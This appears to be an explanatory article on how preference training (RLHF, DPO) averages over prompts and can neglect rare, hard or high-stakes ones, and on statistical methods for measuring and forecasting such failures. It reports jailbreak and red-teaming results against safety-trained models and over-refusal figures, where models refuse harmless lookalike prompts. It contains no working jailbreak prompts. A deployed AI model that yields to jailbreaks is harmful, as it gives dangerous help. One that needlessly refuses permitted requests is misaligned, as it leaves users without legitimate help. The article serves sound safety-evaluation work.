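# Protecting alignment on rare and hard prompts when training favors the easy majority

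## How preference training averages over prompts

Preference training is a stage in making a language model, an AI program that produces text by predicting what comes next. After its first training, on an enormous body of text, a model tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Developers then train it to answer, and in preference training they refine its answers using judgments about which of two responses is better. Much of an AI assistant's tone, helpfulness and caution comes from this stage. The training improves an average over many thousands of prompts, and that average can be good even when the model does badly on a few uncommon or difficult kinds of prompt. These failures matter when a bad answer could hurt someone. Researchers have proposed several ways to find them and give them more weight in training, and most of the proposals start from how the average is calculated.

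### Preference pairs, RLHF and DPO

A prompt is the text a user sends to a model, and a response is the text the model sends back. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records only which response a judge preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected." The judge may be a paid labeler or another AI model.

The classic way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers first wrote good answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. For each prompt in a second set of 33,000, labelers ranked four to nine responses; a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs. The team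 used these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model altered to output a single number for the quality of a response. Finally, the model trained on the labelers' answers responded to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted that model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Turning "this one is better" into a number takes an assumption about how quality produces preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

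$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the reward, or score, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 in favor of $y_c$ gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average of $-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$ over all the pairs, which is small when the model assigns high probability to the judges' choices.

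The reinforcement learning step then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from $D$ and the model's own responses to them. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the same prompts and responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.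 Without the penalty, training could push the model toward strange responses that the reward model scores highly only because its training data contained nothing like them.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the problem above:

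$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and scales up the responses with high reward; $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on preference pairs. Write $s(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the reward that the model in training implies for a response, with the $Z(x)$ term left out. The loss is then

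$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $D$ is the set of preference pairs. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model.

Reward fitting, RLHF and DPO all optimize an expectation, $\mathbb{E}$. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that an RLHF program draws a batch of prompts, generates responses and averages the rewards over the batch. Lambert also describes how preference training has become one component among several, with much of the newer effort going into reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. According to *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training for reasoning and agent models "still largely maximizes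 expected reward".

### The average as a sum over groups

Suppose that someone sorts the training prompts into groups. These could be topics or tasks, or they could be groups of people with different preferences; Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, allow for all of these. Write $p_g$ for the share of the data that falls in group $g$, and $L_g$ for the average loss within that group. Then the overall average loss is

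$$L = \sum_g p_g L_g$$

This identity holds for any grouping, and it shows that a group's influence on the objective depends on both its share and its loss. A group with a 1% share can have a very high loss and barely change the total. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss combined with a high loss for some small group. Their example is a speech recognizer with high overall accuracy and many errors on minority accents. They also point out that a group's share can shrink over time, because badly served users leave and stop supplying data, so the group counts for even less the next time the developers train the system.

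In preference training, each type of prompt's share of the average depends on which prompts the developers happened to collect. In InstructGPT's reward-model data, 45.6% of customers' prompts were requests to generate text and 1.9% were requests to extract information from a text. With those shares, a given improvement on generation raises the average 24 times as much as the same improvement on extraction. The shares reflect what people with early access to OpenAI's service typed, rather than any decision about how important each task was.

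A plain average over pairs gives a prompt with 36 pairs six times the weight of a prompt with six. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by grouping all the pairs from each prompt and dividing their summed loss by the number of pairs. Without this correction, $p_g$ is a group's share of pairs rather than prompts, and a group can gain weight merely because labelers compared more responses for it.

Comparing two possible improvements on a set of 1,000 prompts shows how far the average can mislead. Of these prompts, 990 are easy and fail 1% of the time, while 10 are hard and fail 60% of the time. Each failure counts as a loss of 1 and each success as 0, so the average loss is the failure rate.

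| | Expected failures, 990 easy prompts | Expected failures, 10 hard prompts | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9.9 | 6.0 | 1.59% |
| Easy failure rate cut to 0.2% | 1.98 | 6.0 | 0.80% |
| Hard failure rate halved to 30% | 9.9 | 3.0 | 1.29% |

Improving the model on easy prompts lowers the average failure rate to 0.80% but leaves its performance on hard prompts unchanged. Even eliminating every failure on hard prompts would lower the average only to 0.99%. A developer who chooses between the two models by their average score will therefore choose the one that fails 60% of the time on hard prompts.

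Whether that is the wrong choice depends on how much harm each failure does. The first change prevents about 7.9 failures and the second prevents 3, so the second is better if a failure on a hard prompt does more than about 2.6 times the harm of a failure on an easy one. The true ratio is far higher if the easy failures are clumsy sentences and the hard ones are bad advice to someone in danger, but if all the failures are clumsy sentences, the average favors the right change. An unweighted average sets the ratio at 1 without anyone having to justify that number.

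Adding a safety requirement does not help if the requirement is also an average. Some developers train a second scoring model to measure harm, with positive scores for unsafe responses, and require the average harm score to be zero or less. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give a counterexample with two prompts. The response to one prompt has a harm score of −10 and the response to the other has a score of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the requirement even though the second response is unsafe.

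The same offsetting can happen within a single prompt, because the RLHF objective also averages over the responses a model might give to it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe responses can offset harmful ones in this average, so that a rare, severe failure hardly shows.

This arithmetic has limits, as DPO shows. Lambert observes that DPO gives every preference pair equal weight, which is true of the loss. But Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair's effect on the update scales with the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong ranking. Imagine 990 pairs that the model ranks correctly with a reward gap of 4, and 10 that it ranks wrongly with a gap of 1. Each easy pair then gets a factor of 0.018 and each hard pair a factor of 0.73, so the hard pairs are 1% of the data but carry about 29% of the total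 weight in the update. In the ideal solution $\pi^*$ above, prompts' shares of the data do not appear, because it sets the best response probabilities for each prompt separately. Shares matter in a real model because all prompts use the same parameters and training is finite, so whether averaging leads to neglect needs to be tested.

### Rare, hard, high in stakes, ambiguous

The ten prompts in the example are both rare and hard. People often confuse these two properties with each other and with two more, how much harm a failure does and whether there is agreement on what a good answer would be. A prompt can have any one of the four without the others.

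The prompt "How many miles is 12 furlongs?" is rare, but it is easy for a model that knows there are eight furlongs in a mile. It has one right answer, 1.5, and the stakes are low. Rarity depends on the data, so the same question would be common in a horse-racing app.

Requests like "Summarize this article in exactly four sentences" are common, an extra sentence harms nobody, and anyone can count the sentences. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could struggle to write a summary in a set number of sentences. How hard a prompt is depends on the model as well as the prompt, so a prompt that was hard in 2022 may be easy now.

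Prompts can be hard for a model because they are rare in training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it accepted false premises because few training prompts contained them. Yet the same model could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although non-English text and code were also a tiny part of its preference training. Ramesh and colleagues list imbalanced data and difficulty as separate reasons why a group may do badly, so extra weight may do little for a kind of prompt that is already common in training but that the model still handles badly.

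*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the mean reward-model score of several sampled responses as a proxy for a prompt's difficulty, with a low mean marking a difficult prompt. This has the advantage of keeping hardness separate from rarity. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, however, adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. Preference pairs therefore show which of two responses to the same prompt is better, but not how scores compare across prompts. A low mean may reflect bad responses or just a low baseline for that prompt.

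Preference pairs don't record how much harm a wrong answer could do. "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?" is a familiar, high-stakes household question. Current models answer it correctly, but a wrong answer could kill someone because the mixture gives off toxic gas. A pair about bleach still enters the DPO loss in the same form as a pair about furlongs. The closest exception Lambert describes is a margin that Meta added to the reward-model loss for Llama 2, which required a larger reward gap where labelers had a stronger preference. The margin reflected strength of preference rather than harm, and Meta dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

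The prompt "Write a birthday message for a colleague" is ambiguous. Such requests are common and harmless, and most responses are acceptable, but one judge will prefer a warm message and another a funny one. This kind of disagreement is widespread. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had a single labeler because of cost. The data therefore record a clear preference even where a second labeler might well have chosen the opposite.

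Ambiguous pairs are easy to mistake for hard ones because both produce a high loss. If judges split evenly over a pair, the best possible reward model predicts 50%, and its loss on that pair stays at $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however long the training runs. On a clear pair that it ranks correctly with a reward gap of 3, the loss is about 0.05. A developer who selects pairs with high loss will therefore collect matters of taste along with real failures, and training harder on the matters of taste mostly teaches the model the preferences of whoever labeled them. Averaging the judges' preferences does not always solve this problem. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that where a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of labelers from that group should perhaps count for more.

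## Measuring failures on rare and hard prompts

An ordinary test set is poor at finding failures on rare prompts because it contains so few of them. In 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 prompts will contain about five such prompts, and a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none.

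Five prompts are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. If the model fails on 20% of prompts of a given kind, it has a 33% chance of handling all five correctly. If it fails on one of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 0.5% to 72%.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose that a model fails with probability $p$ on each prompt. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

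$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless. How much a zero count shows also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for failures, which for a language model means how well the grader recognizes a bad response.

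Zero failures on 10,000 random prompts puts the overall failure rate below about 0.03%. The model could still be failing on 45% of the prompts in the group that makes up 0.05% of prompts, since those failures would add only about 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. The rule applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender groups in drug trials. To show that the group's failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs to run about 300 of its prompts without a failure. Collecting that many by random sampling would take about 600,000 prompts.

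Estimating a small rate precisely is harder still. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ to calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs.

Even a very large sample can be too small to measure rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method, as tested, could not be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

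An alternative is to collect prompts that are likely to cause failures. This finds failures efficiently but doesn't show how often they happen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated red teaming, which uses software to search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The search moves toward prompts that succeed, so the share of successful prompts depends on how the search was run and doesn't measure how often users would encounter failures.

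Williams and colleagues studied behaviors whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, and found that replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. For the same categories, predictions from OpenAI's sets of prompts that earlier models had handled badly were correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer therefore needs both a random sample to estimate frequencies and a targeted one to test rare prompts.

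### Four measures and their blind spots

Once there are enough prompts, someone has to turn the results into a number. Write $q_i$ for the probability that the model's response to prompt $i$ is a failure. Four summaries are common:

- The mean failure rate is the average of $q_i$ over all prompts.
- The worst-group rate is the average of $q_i$ within whichever predefined group has the highest average.
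- Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of $q_i$ over the worst chosen share of prompts, such as the worst tenth.
- The at-least-once rate is the share of prompts on which the model fails at least once in $N$ attempts. If the attempts are independent, its expected value is the average of $1-(1-q_i)^N$.

Two hypothetical models are tested on ten prompts. Model A fails 1% of the time on nine prompts and 50% of the time on the tenth. Model B fails 5.9% of the time on every prompt. For the worst-group rate, the prompts form two groups of five.

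| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Worst-group rate | 10.8% | 5.9% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 50% | 5.9% |
| At least one failure in 10 attempts | 18.6% | 45.6% |
| At least one failure in 100 attempts | 67.1% | 99.8% |

The models have the same mean. A is far worse by CVaR, and B is worse by the at-least-once rate. Both rankings are valid, because A is dangerous to the people who send the tenth prompt, while B will eventually fail on nearly any prompt if someone keeps sending it.

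The worst-group rate depends on how the prompts are grouped. Here the bad prompt shares a group with four easy ones, so its 50% failure rate is averaged down to 10.8%. In a group of its own, the rate would have been 50%. The measure can miss a failure entirely if it is spread across several groups or falls in a group that nobody thought to define.

CVaR doesn't require groups, but it needs a decent estimate of $q_i$ for each prompt. If the tester samples only one response per prompt and marks it pass or fail, the worst-tenth CVaR is ten times the mean failure rate, capped at 100%, so it adds no information beyond that mean. Sampling several responses per prompt fixes this, but some prompts will land in the worst tenth through bad luck, which biases the estimate. The tester can remove that bias by choosing the worst prompts on one batch of responses and measuring them on a fresh batch.

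The result also depends on how CVaR is defined. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harms, defines it as the average risk among prompts at or above the 95th percentile. For scores that vary smoothly, those are the worst 5% of prompts. But applying the same formula to model A at the 90th percentile gives a cutoff of 1%. Every prompt is at or above that cutoff, so the "tail" average includes all of them and comes out at 5.9%. With small test sets or many tied scores, it is safer to sort the prompts and average the worst tenth directly.

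The at-least-once rate means little without $N$, since it climbs toward 100% as $N$ grows for any prompt that can fail at all. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no tricks in the wording. With one response per request, always choosing the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it did so at least once for 74.0%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so two models that tie on a single response can differ over repeated samples.

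Such figures depend heavily on the grader's accuracy. If a grader wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, and each request is sampled 10,000 times, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if the model never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges make errors. At large $N$, a person should check the flagged responses before anyone quotes the rate.

### When the mean and the at-least-once rate disagree

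These measures can also give different results in real comparisons of training methods. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained models to refuse harmful requests without losing reasoning ability. In their method, the model writes its own responses while a frozen copy of it, given an extra instruction that encourages refusal, supplies target probabilities for each successive piece of text. They compared this with ThinkSafe, an existing method in which the model imitates a fixed set of safe responses it generated beforehand.

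One test combined 159 kinds of harmful request with a collection of human-written jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. For Qwen3-8B, the mean success rates of the attacks were close, at 1.40% after ThinkSafe and 0.70% after self-distillation. But at least one jailbreak worked on 90.6% of the requests after ThinkSafe, compared with 61.6% after self-distillation. For the smaller R1-Distill-1.5B, which method looked safer depended on the measure. Self-distillation had the higher mean success rate, 31.5% against 26.1%, but the lower share of requests on which at least one jailbreak worked, 96.9% against 100%.

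A few jailbreaks that work on almost everything can produce both a low mean success rate and a high at-least-once rate. If one of 100 jailbreaks always succeeded and the rest always failed, the mean would be 1% and the at-least-once rate would be 100%. This is also a reason for caution about the improvement on Qwen3-8B, since blocking one or two very effective jailbreaks could account for much of it. A table of success rates by jailbreak would show whether it did more clearly than either summary statistic.

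The better measure depends on who the failure harms. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so the at-least-once rate matters more. Someone in distress may ask once and act on the answer, so the relevant measure is the failure rate on a single attempt, averaged over prompts like theirs rather than over all prompts.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

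All four measures describe only the prompts in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that would appear only among many more prompts. A model that answers a prompt safely may still have had a small chance of answering it harmfully. The largest of these chances tend to grow predictably as the number of prompts grows, and the method uses this pattern to forecast failures.

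The method starts from each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a randomly sampled response shows the unwanted behavior. Estimating $p$ by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so most of the experiments substituted the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes only one pass through the model to compute.

The extreme quantile $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries should be near $Q(n)$. A test of 900 queries can estimate $Q(100)$ directly, but it is far too small to estimate $Q(90{,}000)$ that way.

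To bridge the gap, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for a broad class of distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at the high end:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

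The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they set $S = 1/n$, solve for the score, and convert it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose the line puts the worst query in 100 at a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 at $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each factor of ten, so the forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000. At that scale, a model that looked safe in testing would have at least one query that produces the behavior about once in 60 attempts.

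The main experiments covered requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. They used two Claude models and the versions of both from before assistant training. Across these settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

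The straight-line forecast had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. The direction of the errors matters more for safety than their size, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The straight-line forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the baseline was too low 72% of the time.

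Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This held in their experiments because they randomly split one pool of machine-written queries. It can fail in deployment, where users change what they ask and attackers adapt to the model. The fitted line also depends on only ten points, so one unusual query can change its slope.

In a follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The unwanted behavior was starting a response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

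They explain how the method can tend to overestimate in one study and underestimate in another. Random error in placing the ten highest scores usually pushes the forecast up. A tail that bends away from the straight line can push it either way. A rare, dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test pushes it down, because the line describes only the prompts in the test. In one of their constructed tests, such prompts made up 0.32% of all prompts. A test of 44 prompts would usually contain none, while a deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one.

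This result means that the forecast is least reliable for rare prompts. Even a perfectly random test sample can miss the group that decides the outcome, so the forecast has to be run separately on each important group, with enough prompts from each.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. However, making a model more predictable does not necessarily make it safer. In a version without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak on unseen prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

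Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness, which is the reliance on the probability of one fixed sentence. They use importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful response. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

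Because the estimates took less compute, they could also test how much wording matters. They had another AI model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without attempting a jailbreak. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several powers of ten, so a result from one phrasing is a poor estimate for that kind of prompt. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 under the rewording that raised it most.

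Testers without access to a model's weights can use Eshra and colleagues' method, which needs only prompts and responses. It estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second, and 30% of those reach the target, the target's probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. So far they have applied the method to excessively long and repetitive responses. They generate the prompts from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, and they caution that these probabilities do not estimate how often real users will see the behavior.

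### A testing procedure

Developers should define the groups of prompts before training starts, for example by topic, language, kind of user, or whether a bad answer could do serious harm. A developer who picks groups after seeing the results can almost always find one with a high failure rate. Even with groups fixed in advance, the highest measured failure rate tends to overstate that group's true rate. If 20 groups of 100 prompts each all have a true failure rate of 10%, the worst will show about 16% by chance. Testing that group again on new prompts gives a fairer estimate.

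Each group then needs enough prompts, which means oversampling the rare groups. About 300 prompts with no failures can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that a new model has cut a group's rate from 10% to 5% takes around 435 prompts per model, for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Because small changes in wording can matter so much, each situation should appear in several phrasings.

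Oversampling distorts the overall failure rate, but weighting each group's rate by its share of real use corrects this. For example, suppose a test has 1,000 prompts from a group that makes up 0.05% of real use, with 100 failures, and 9,000 other prompts, with 90 failures. The raw failure rate is 1.9%, but the corrected rate is 1.0%. The group's own rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 12%. A random sample of the same size would include about five prompts from the group.

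Kim and colleagues automated this idea. They found that a model's failures on simple mathematics problems cluster around a few inputs. On one problem template, for example, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their program learns to sample such inputs more often and gives each one proportionally less weight, which reduced the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of up to 156. The method Kim and colleagues used relies on problems with blanks that can be filled with different names and numbers. Because conversations about a medical emergency don't have such blanks, people still have to define most of the groups that matter for safety.

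The test prompts must not be used for training or for choosing between methods or settings. Those choices need a separate development set, and the test set should be used only at the end. All phrasings of one request should go in the same set, whether training, development or test. Otherwise, the final test will partly measure whether the model remembers its training prompts.

Every failure rate should have a confidence interval, and a rate of zero should have an upper limit. The prompt should be the unit of counting. Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so treating ten responses to each of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent results makes the interval too narrow. A simple remedy is to resample whole prompts, with all their responses, many times and see how much the rate varies.

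The test should also include harmless prompts that resemble the dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because a model can lower its harmful-response rate by refusing more. In the study by Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful responses to an average of 3.9% of harmful prompts after self-distillation, compared with 13.8% after ThinkSafe. But the self-distilled model also refused 11.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.6% for the ThinkSafe model.

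Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common the harmless lookalikes are. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 prompts are dangerous and 5,000 are harmless but similar. Cutting the failure rate on the dangerous prompts by 10 percentage points prevents 5 bad responses. If the same change raises the refusal rate on the harmless ones by 7 points, it causes 350 needless refusals. The change is then worth making only if a bad response does more than 70 times as much harm as a needless refusal.

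## Finding out whether ordinary training has neglected them

A high failure rate on rare prompts does not show that training for average performance caused the failures. The prompts may have been hard for the model all along, or the labels may be wrong. There is even a mathematical argument that a prompt's share of the data should make no difference.

### Why a prompt's share might not matter

Suppose that the rewards are exactly right and that the model can set its response probabilities for each prompt separately. Write $p(x)$ for prompt $x$'s share of the training prompts. The RLHF objective is then a weighted sum with one bracket per prompt:

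$$\sum_x p(x)\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

As in the derivation of DPO, write the reward as $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $\pi^*$ is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Each bracket then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

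The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best choice for every prompt. Multiplying a bracket by $p(x)$ changes how much it adds to the total, but not which probabilities maximize it.

For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses to a prompt equally often. If one response's reward is 1 higher than the other's and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best model gives that response 88% of the time, whether the prompt makes up half of the data or a millionth of it.

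Ramesh and colleagues show that the same $\pi^*$ also maximizes the worst group's result. In this idealized setting, it is already the best solution for every group, so a special method cannot improve on it.

### What breaks the argument

Real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so a change that improves one answer alters others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that if the model can represent the true rewards and has enough data, DPO finds them regardless of how often each comparison occurs. If the model can't represent them, DPO finds the closest fit, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs.

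Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and its probabilities for the three are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't make A more likely without making B less likely. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has a probability of 33%.

When $\beta$ is 2 and nearly all the pairs compare A with C, DPO raises $\theta$ to about 0.5 because A is better than C. This cuts the probability of B, the best response, to 19% and the average reward from 2 to about 1.88. If nearly all the pairs compare A with B instead, $\theta$ falls to about −0.25 and the probability of B rises to 42%. Both cases have unlimited data and the same rewards behind the labels, so the difference comes only from the mix of comparisons.

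RLHF with accurate rewards avoids this failure, because its reinforcement learning step cannot lower the average reward. But in a restricted model, Gopalan and colleagues' formula for the RLHF solution still contains the distribution of prompts.

Rare prompts also supply fewer labels. If labelers pick the better of two responses 75% of the time, the majority of five independent labels will be wrong about 10% of the time. A reward model can generalize from similar prompts, but it may do so incorrectly. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025), a proposal for repairing reward models, describes them as often failing on rare inputs. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey about rare facts, describes the training data of language models as heavily biased toward common cases. Both are general descriptions, not measurements on dangerous prompts. If the reward model swapped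 the two scores in the earlier example, the ideal solution would give the worse response 88% of the time, and longer training would bring the model closer to that solution.

Finally, $\pi^*$ is the policy that perfect optimization would reach. Real training stops after a limited number of updates, and most of them come from common prompts.

### How DPO favors misranked pairs

DPO partly corrects for this, because misranked pairs have more effect on each update. Call $m = s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)$ the margin of a pair. One training step moves the parameters in proportion to

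$$\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong ranking, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $m$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's.

In the earlier example, with easy margins of 4, the hard 1% of pairs carried about 29% of the weight. That share changes as training goes on. Consider 99 easy pairs and one hard pair:

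| Margin of each easy pair | Margin of the hard pair | Summed factors, 99 easy pairs | Factor, hard pair | Hard pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49.5 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 2 | −1 | 11.8 | 0.73 | 6% |
| 4 | −1 | 1.78 | 0.73 | 29% |
| 6 | −1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 75% |

DPO starts from the reference model, so every margin begins at zero and the hard pair has 1% of the weight. A margin of −1 means that training has moved the model the wrong way on that pair. Updates on other pairs can cause this. The easy pairs lose influence as the model improves on them, and once their margins pass about 4.9, the hard pair outweighs all 99 of them together, but a run that stops while the easy margins are near 2 ends before this happens.

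The sums in the table ignore the direction in which each pair pushes the parameters, so they can't be used to predict whether the hard pair will improve. If the easy pairs have a margin of 4 and all push in a single direction that makes the hard pair worse, their combined push is more than twice as strong as the hard pair's. If they push equally hard in unrelated directions, their pushes mostly cancel, leaving a combined push of about 0.18, compared with 0.73 for the hard pair.

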